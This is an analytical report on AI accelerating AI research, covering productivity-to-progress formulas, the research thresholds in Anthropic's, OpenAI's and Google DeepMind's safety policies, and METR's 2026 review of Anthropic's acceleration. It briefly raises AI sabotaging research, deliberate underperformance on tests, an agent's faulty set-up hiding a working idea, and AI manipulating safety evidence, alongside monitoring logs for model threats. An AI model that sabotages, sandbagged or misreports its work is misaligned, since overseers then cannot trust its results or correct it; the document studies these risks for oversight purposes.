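However, Epoch AI's scores may understate how much of its work it can hand over to AI. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. If it keeps dropping tasks this way, the test will always consist of tasks that AI can't yet do, and a reader who looks only at the pass rate could conclude that nothing is changing.

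The chart-making task also fits the pattern of drift. Epoch AI had a sensible reason to hand it over and did so as soon as the work was good enough. A model may improve from meeting 65 percent of the requirements to meeting 95 percent without taking over a single task, and meeting the last 5 percent may then lead to several handovers at once.

### From more code to faster progress

If AI keeps taking over tasks while people still set the direction, how much faster does research go? Much of the public argument about this compares numbers that measure different things. The table below shows one calculation, from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to an estimate of how much research speeds up.

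| Quantity | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | Code merged per person per day, relative to before AI | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | How many times faster people would have to do everything, without AI, to produce as much | 8^0.5 = 2.83 |
| Research speed-up | How much faster the company finds better algorithms, with the same computing power | 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 |
| Overall acceleration | How much faster AI improves, counting gains from larger training runs | (2/3 × 1.77) + 1/3 = 1.5 |

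In July 2026, Kwa published a way to estimate research uplift from an increase in code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. He uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output equals code^0.5 × other work^0.5. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

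This is more than Amdahl's law seems to allow, since making half the work instantaneous can only double a project's speed. But Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of coding and thinking, while in Kwa's model researchers can do more of one and less of the other. They might write code to test twenty versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is best.

Kwa argues that Anthropic's staff may be using extra code to replace some of their other work. Suppose each project needs a fixed amount of code, and writing it takes half of people's time. If they could write code instantly, they would have twice as much time for everything else, so they would finish twice as many projects and need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, so either the extra code replaces some of the other work or a lot of it is of little use.

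Some of the new code is probably of little use. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If AI-written code at Anthropic is longer than it needs to be by that central factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps less with important code, then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code did almost nothing for research, the simple formula would give about 1.5. Kwa considers such large corrections unlikely and puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much of its new code is unnecessary.

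In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that research speeds up by uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45, because faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. He also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers do. On these assumptions, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3.

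Kwa uses the same formula but expects the research speed-up to double at an uplift of around 3.5. This is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate, which is for doubling overall progress.

Anthropic's estimate conflicts with Greenblatt's. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as important, and the company estimated that this would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. By Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, though he doesn't trust the formula for changes that large.

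The disagreement depends mostly on how much research needs chips rather than labour. Greenblatt considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would take an uplift of 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7, and an uplift of 21 at 0.3. Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.25, only slightly below this range.

What staff meant when they said they produced four times as much may also matter. An employee with four times the output on current projects may be doing work that wasn't worth doing before. Greenblatt also distinguishes making people faster from adding more people of the same kind, which helps less because they have to coordinate. His guess for the true uplift in April was about 1.55. If Anthropic privately agreed, ten times the observed uplift would be about 15-fold, which is within his range. He complained that the company hadn't explained its survey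 or its conversion well enough for anyone to tell.

Later evidence favours Greenblatt's conversion over Anthropic's, but not his guess about uplift. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, for example, Greenblatt's formula would put the uplift at about 3.7, close to what staff had reported in March. An exponent of 0.25 would put it at about 18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is roughly what his formula gives for an uplift of 1.55.

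This test is imperfect. METR's range for the acceleration is about 1.3 to 3, and much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's chip supply is also growing quickly, which speeds up experiments no matter who designs them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in the company's spending on computing power at about fourfold a year. Still, the human bottleneck hasn't held research back as much as Anthropic's April estimate implied, so a company can greatly accelerate its research while people still set the direction.

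### What people still add

The human contributions that still limit the loop are shrinking at different speeds, and nobody has measured some of them at all.

| What people contribute | How AI does now | How fast the human part is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a well-defined experiment | Better than skilled people when a number defines success | AI overtook them within about a year |
| Choosing the next step in a project | Usually better than a researcher's bad choices and worse than the good ones | On bad choices, from 51 to 64 percent in five months; unknown on good ones |
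| Designing an evaluation worth running | No design that METR's staff found useful | From clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year |
| Noticing that a result comes from a faulty set-up | Serious mistakes, as in Epoch AI's pilot experiment | No measured trend |
| Coordinating projects, choosing problems and dropping them | People still do this at both companies | No measured trend |

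The last two rows may be shrinking as fast as the others. A year ago, few people would have guessed how quickly models would get better at choosing next steps, and Anthropic thinks research taste may be another skill that AI lacks only for a while. But AI may need a new idea that no one has had yet to acquire it. The evidence can't settle this, because most tests use work that is easy to grade.

A human contribution can also shrink even if AI doesn't improve. People limit the loop only if they sometimes overrule the agents, which takes time and knowledge of the details. A researcher with twenty projects may have to take an agent's word that an idea failed. If the agent had set a text limit too low, as GPT-6 Astra did, the team might never learn that the idea worked.

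## Where do developers' safety policies draw the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that covers AI's part in AI research and sets thresholds at which the company has promised to add safeguards or make a formal judgement. The thresholds depend on what a model can do or how fast AI is improving. None of them depends on how little influence people have over the research, although Anthropic has a reporting rule that comes close. A company could therefore hand over almost the whole research loop to AI without crossing a threshold in its own policy.

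### Anthropic's threshold since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

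- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress it ever sustained without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
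- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Because these gains multiply, a company progressing at double the rate would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year rather than 18-fold.

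Doubling overall progress also takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the initial productivity uplift needed at four to nine times. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that Anthropic would need an uplift of about tenfold, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

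Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. They then share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the board consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic needs approval from both bodies only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

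Anthropic must get an outside review once it concludes that a model crosses the research threshold, but only if its public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version of the report and comment on it publicly.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to do four main things:

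- carry out ambitious research on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them

Some of this began long before any crossing, since Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

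Anthropic asks much more of the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this level should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals of their own, and that no malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. But it says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone. It also warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind such arguments, so the evidence could be manipulated.

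Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it would have to decide at the time.

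### How Anthropic's line moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because it feared that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate its models. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025 and has rewritten it three times since.

| In force from | What met the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level ("AI R&D-4") | AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | A junior employee at Anthropic |
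| March 2025, higher level ("AI R&D-5") | AI could cause two years of progress in one | The average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress into one | The rate from 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubled because of AI | The rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help |
| July 2026 | The same two routes, with a stricter test of doubling | That rate and the fastest rate Anthropic ever sustained without AI's help |

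Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) quantified the higher level. Anthropic estimated that a year of progress between 2018 and 2024 was equivalent to a 35-fold increase in training computing power: 4.2-fold from more chips, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after the main training. Making two years of such progress in one year would be equivalent to an increase of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold.

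The lower level was closer to how people delegate in practice. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to protect the model better against theft and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic could rule this level out if a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, because it could then assume that the model couldn't replace a researcher either. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it promised to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

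On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach the lower level, but admitted that confidently ruling that level out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, a complete rewrite of the policy took effect, and it no longer included the entry-level researcher test.

The rewrite raised the threshold and changed what Anthropic has to establish. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold, but under the 2026 policies the threshold applies once Anthropic determines that it has been reached. Uncertainty about where a model stands used to be a reason to apply safeguards and can now be a reason not to.

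The concern behind the lower level was that AI inside the company might sabotage its work. Anthropic moved this concern to a separate threshold for misaligned AI, and it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But the new policy no longer has a point at which the company must stop and recognise that AI can do a junior researcher's whole job.

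The next two changes affected how Anthropic measures acceleration. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at whether "a model" could compress two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace of AI progress, and added that a model could also meet the threshold by replacing all research staff.

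The July change excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would halve the pace of progress, but AI doubles it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic could have met the April threshold in this case, but it can't meet the July one. It explained that AI might only keep making up for the slowdown, and that the threshold is meant to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

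This revision makes sense if the danger is an explosion in capabilities. It is less useful for noticing delegation, because AI might be doing most of the research whether progress has doubled or stalled.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is at the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is at the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

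A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document also has risk tiers for loss of control, alongside those for hacking, weapons and manipulation.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends how to classify models and which safeguards to use. The company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. At the High level, OpenAI has to protect the model more strictly against theft. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It has promised to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. On paper, this goes much further than anything Anthropic has promised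 to do alone.

OpenAI placed GPT-5 below the High level for self-improvement in August 2025. Its figures from 2026 could support a rating of High or one below it. The agent hours described earlier amount to a lot of assistance, but the agents often still needed help with tasks of a few hours, and a mid-career engineer with that record wouldn't count as very capable. However, the definition of High refers to the effect on researchers, and a tireless assistant who often needs help could still have a large effect.

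OpenAI has a clearer precedent for hacking. In 2026 it said that, based on test results and experts' assessments, it couldn't "rule out" Critical hacking abilities in a new model, so it acted without waiting for proof that the model had them. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, it would have to act as soon as it could no longer show that a model was below the line.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI does this. The main complaint in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* is that the company certifies itself. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none tested it for self-improvement. The critique also points out that OpenAI never explained how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Nor did OpenAI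 explain which safeguards would satisfy the Critical standard. Leaving the safeguards undefined is somewhat cautious, since OpenAI has to halt until it defines them. But it could write the definition in the week it needs it, when the pressure to set a low standard would be greatest.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. AI reaches the "uplift" level if it has sped up AI development, or could speed it up, so much that progress is substantially faster than between 2020 and 2024 (for example, twice as fast). It reaches the "autonomy" level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, for about the same total cost. The September 2025 revision kept a level of each kind.

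The company tests models regularly and sets an alert below each level so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. Internal councils then review the response. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft for the autonomy level than for the uplift level.

AI that could replace the research staff at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's, because Anthropic's permits a higher cost. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so Anthropic's threshold would give an earlier warning.

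### Capability, speed and involvement

These thresholds answer different questions, so delegation can affect one without affecting the others.

| Kind of threshold | Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could AI do? | Replace all research staff | Act as a superhuman research scientist | Automate any team that works on improving AI |
| Speed | How fast is AI improving because of AI? | Twice the fastest earlier rate | Five times the 2024 rate | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate |
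| Involvement | How much do people still affect the research? | A reporting rule only | None | None |

OpenAI's High level falls between capability and speed, because it describes a model's ability by how much the model helps the staff.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if the public can't use the model. Anthropic doesn't define that phrase. This is the only rule in the three policies that depends on people no longer being involved in the work, and it requires only that Anthropic analyse and report the risk.

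Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends partly on how the company uses its models. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Each task handed to AI increases reliance and usually access, so gradual delegation moves a company towards this threshold even if the models stay the same. Again, the main consequence of reaching it is a fuller public account of the risk.

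### What tests of a model can catch

Capability thresholds have practical advantages over thresholds based on the pace of progress. A company can test a model before releasing it, or before letting its own staff use it widely, but it can measure a change in the pace of progress only after doing some of the research. It can compare two models by giving them the same tasks. Outside evaluators can repeat the tests without learning how the company trains its models. If a model fails an easy test, the company can also rule out a much harder ability, as Anthropic did for a while with its eight-hour software tasks.

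The last advantage disappears once models pass the easy test. According to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by the summer of 2026, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. Harder tests cost more to make, and a test of whether AI can replace an entire research staff would have to include months of work that nobody knows how to score.

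When its tests stopped being useful, Anthropic relied more on surveying its staff. METR reviewed the survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was unhelpful. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key area of research.

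Staff surveys can also miss gradual delegation. If Anthropic asks researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, they may picture the junior colleague's job as it is now, after AI has taken over the coding. The remaining tasks are the ones AI does worst, so researchers can keep answering "no" even as AI takes over more of the job.

Companies also usually test one model at a time. But people can delegate more work to the same model by giving an agent access to more systems or letting it approve another agent's changes, and testing the model would not detect this. Anthropic has partly addressed the gap by also measuring its overall pace. On consecutive days in November 2026, for example, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the research threshold and that the company's overall progress had met it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*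 (2026) describes a further step, a roadmap in which Anthropic treats the speed of research separately from safeguards for individual models.

Measuring speed captures the combined effect of all the models, tools and habits in a company, which makes it attractive for a process built from many small steps. But the evidence comes late, because the research behind benchmark results is already over by the time they show that progress has accelerated, as Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). If a company needs a year of new models to be sure of the trend, the hypothetical team described earlier, which hands over one decision every quarter, will have handed over four more by then.

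This is why it matters that Anthropic can meet its threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. A forecast can come early enough to be useful. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores, and good evidence about why research has accelerated also tends to show how to accelerate it. METR reports that Anthropic made its redactions in the November study because the evidence could help other AI developers speed up too.

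### One path through all three

The table below shows a hypothetical company that delegates a little more of its research to AI every month for two years. Ryan Greenblatt's formula from the previous section converts the researchers' uplift into the pace of progress, where 1 is the fastest pace the company sustained before AI helped much. The last column gives the share of agents' recommendations that people change.

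| Month | What people still do | Uplift | Pace if chips grow as usual | Pace if chips run short | Recommendations that people change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose questions, design experiments, review the code, judge results | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 40 percent |
| 6 | Choose questions, design experiments, judge results | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 25 percent |
| 12 | Choose questions, judge results | 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 12 percent |
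| 18 | Choose questions, approve summaries of results | 6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4 percent |
| 24 | Approve proposals and summaries | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1 percent |

If chips run short, progress without AI falls to 60 percent of its earlier pace, and AI's speedup multiplies this lower pace. The company delegates the same work to AI with or without the shortage.

The company crosses the easiest capability thresholds first. Its agents write all the experiment code from the start, so they can presumably do eight-hour software tasks, which was Anthropic's old checkpoint. The company would probably reach OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's former entry-level researcher threshold around month 12, when agents design, run and analyse experiments.

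The company may never reach the threshold at which AI can replace all its research staff. Suppose that at month 24 the best researchers still choose problems better than AI when they have a week to think. The company's models then can't fully substitute for them. But nobody has a week to think, so people approve what the agents propose. A capability threshold compares AI with what people could do, not with what they actually do in the time they have. A company can therefore end up with AI running its research autonomously, even though its own staff are better at it.

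Whether the company reaches the speed thresholds depends on its chip supply. With the usual supply, it doubles its pace at an uplift of about 5.3, between months 12 and 18, which meets both Anthropic's test and Google DeepMind's example. It could have met Anthropic's test earlier by forecasting the change. By the same formula, OpenAI's fivefold pace would require an uplift of very roughly 34, well above any in the table.

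If chips run short, the company never reaches twice its fastest earlier pace of progress during the two years. Under Anthropic's April wording, it would still have met the doubling threshold between months 12 and 18, because AI makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. Under the wording in place since July, the same company could reach month 24, with people changing only one recommendation in a hundred, and truthfully report that progress hadn't accelerated enough to count.

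A threshold for human involvement would work the same way in both cases. If the company had set one at people changing fewer than one recommendation in twenty, it would have crossed that threshold by month 18, however many chips it had. But none of the three developers has such a threshold. Anthropic's reporting rule might not apply even at month 24, because a person still signs off on every result and the company could fairly deny that its research is "fully" autonomous. The rule is also written for models that Anthropic is deploying for autonomous research, whereas the company in this example deployed its model to write code, then to run experiments, and then to check the results.

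A threshold for human involvement would be harder to use than the example suggests. People might change only 1 percent of the agents' recommendations because they approve almost everything without checking, or because they check carefully and the agents are nearly always right. The figure would be the same in both cases, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could easily raise the figure by making trivial changes.

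## What happened when Anthropic approached its own threshold in 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In February it had rated the risk from automated research as very low, and in August it had said that AI wasn't yet doubling the company's pace. METR studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn, so this case is better documented than any other.

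### The February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evidence came largely from nonpublic sources, which METR lists as internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff.

In a review published in May, METR accepted the conclusion but found that the report didn't support it, partly because the staff survey was weak. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

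METR recommended that Anthropic report more evidence of the kind that changes before acceleration becomes obvious. This was good advice because Anthropic's reports already lagged behind its models. By the time the review of Opus 4.6 came out, the company had tested a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In July 2026, Anthropic tightened its test for whether AI had doubled the speed of research. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible".

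METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader who saw "not yet" would probably have assumed that Anthropic was well below the threshold.

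On 5 November, METR responded to the August report with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

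Anthropic could more easily conclude that it had not yet crossed the threshold than it could have a year earlier, because its policy no longer requires it to treat an uncertain case as a crossing. The central estimate was just under two, so that change probably decided the outcome.

Anthropic could also have met the threshold on a forecast. If its acceleration was already close to a factor of two in August, and it expected AI to help more with each new model, the forecast needed only a little more acceleration. Anthropic held back because it thought its estimate was too high. That is a respectable reason, but the judgement was close, and the public version didn't convey how close it was.

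### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a person-year in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

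METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees. Brinsa points out that outsiders who rely on public launch dates miss this internal date, because a model can help build its successor for some time before anyone outside the company hears of it. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse its requests.

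The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A straight line means steady progress, and a steeper line means faster progress. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the earlier slope, then weighed that comparison with other evidence to reach an overall judgement.

| What METR estimated | Pace relative to the earlier period |
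|---|---|
| Rise in AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same rise under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Rise when the analysis includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for October 2026, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making roughly two years of its former progress in one year. For its overall judgement, METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. That judgement covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that some news coverage omitted. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduces the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

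The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything happened, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what the public data can establish.

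METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's trend may be the better guide to real ability. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

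METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large role in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for the 80 percent figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The METR team wasn't unanimous about the overall doubling either.

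The interviews help explain how delegation could speed up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff clicked emoji to estimate how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work. The average estimate was about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

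People were still involved in the research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. It concluded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

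Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though how much was "hard to say exactly".

The redactions don't make METR's estimate wrong. METR kept control of its conclusions and had little to gain from agreeing with Anthropic's August report, which it criticised. But it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

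METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could therefore say a good deal about how fast the models were improving, but it couldn't verify how much computing power went to making them safe.

### The securities filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Anthropic's original prospectus came out in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identified "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

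On 2 November, Anthropic filed an amended version with a new warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Zinner). Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic also told the news site TechCrunch that its current models hadn't crossed the threshold. The company was still assessing its data, according to a Chinese report on the filing, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026).

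METR published both of its documents three days later. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment "uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a second amendment that it had met the threshold after all, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. Research could not have changed much in that time, so the change was in Anthropic's judgement. METR's report may have influenced that judgement, but Anthropic probably learned little from its publication, since the company must have seen the text before 5 November to redact it. The share sale may also have mattered, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to investors and keep that description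 up to date.

### Had Anthropic already met the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra concluded on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company had already crossed its threshold. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study and read only the redacted report. METR had estimated a doubling of the pace and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so both the pace and its cause seemed to her to meet the policy's test.

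Her argument is strongest on the cause, because the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible. The pace is harder to judge. METR's main benchmark estimate is 1.9, and its comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's fastest earlier pace was 10 percent above the pace in that period, the estimate falls to about 1.7.

Anthropic's policy also compares the current pace of progress with the pace the company would expect today without much help from AI. A doubling is harder to reach by this comparison. For example, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.2. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast, which is short of a doubling.

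The table below shows the same calculation for the paces that METR considered possible. The calculation assumes that the other factors would have had the same effect without AI.

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | AI's speed-up if it caused half the increase | If it caused 80 percent | If it caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

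On METR's central figures, a strict reader of the policy could say that Anthropic hadn't yet observed what the threshold requires. But if the other factors stay the same, the pace would need to rise only from 2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution to count as a doubling. A company that expects its next models to help more with research could easily expect that increase, particularly if nobody foresees a bottleneck.

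Anthropic's and Cotra's positions are therefore both reasonable. They disagree about whether the doubling had already happened or was about to, and the measurements aren't good enough to settle the question. The policy treats both cases the same way, so the difference mainly affects how long Anthropic took to make its announcement. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks plausible, the announcement came 118 days late. At twice the former pace, those 118 days would have brought as much progress as almost eight months did before.

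Cotra also considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She finds it striking that the staff's estimate of a twelvefold uplift is so close to her estimate of tenfold. The match is weak evidence, though, because the staff's figure comes from emoji and hers comes from a simple model.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Some sceptics accept that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025 but doubt that AI was the reason. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied to METR's study by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments begun that year. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the change.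 Anthropic's progress sped up in a similar way about a year later.

On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic benefited from the new training method later than the others. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the industry's leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

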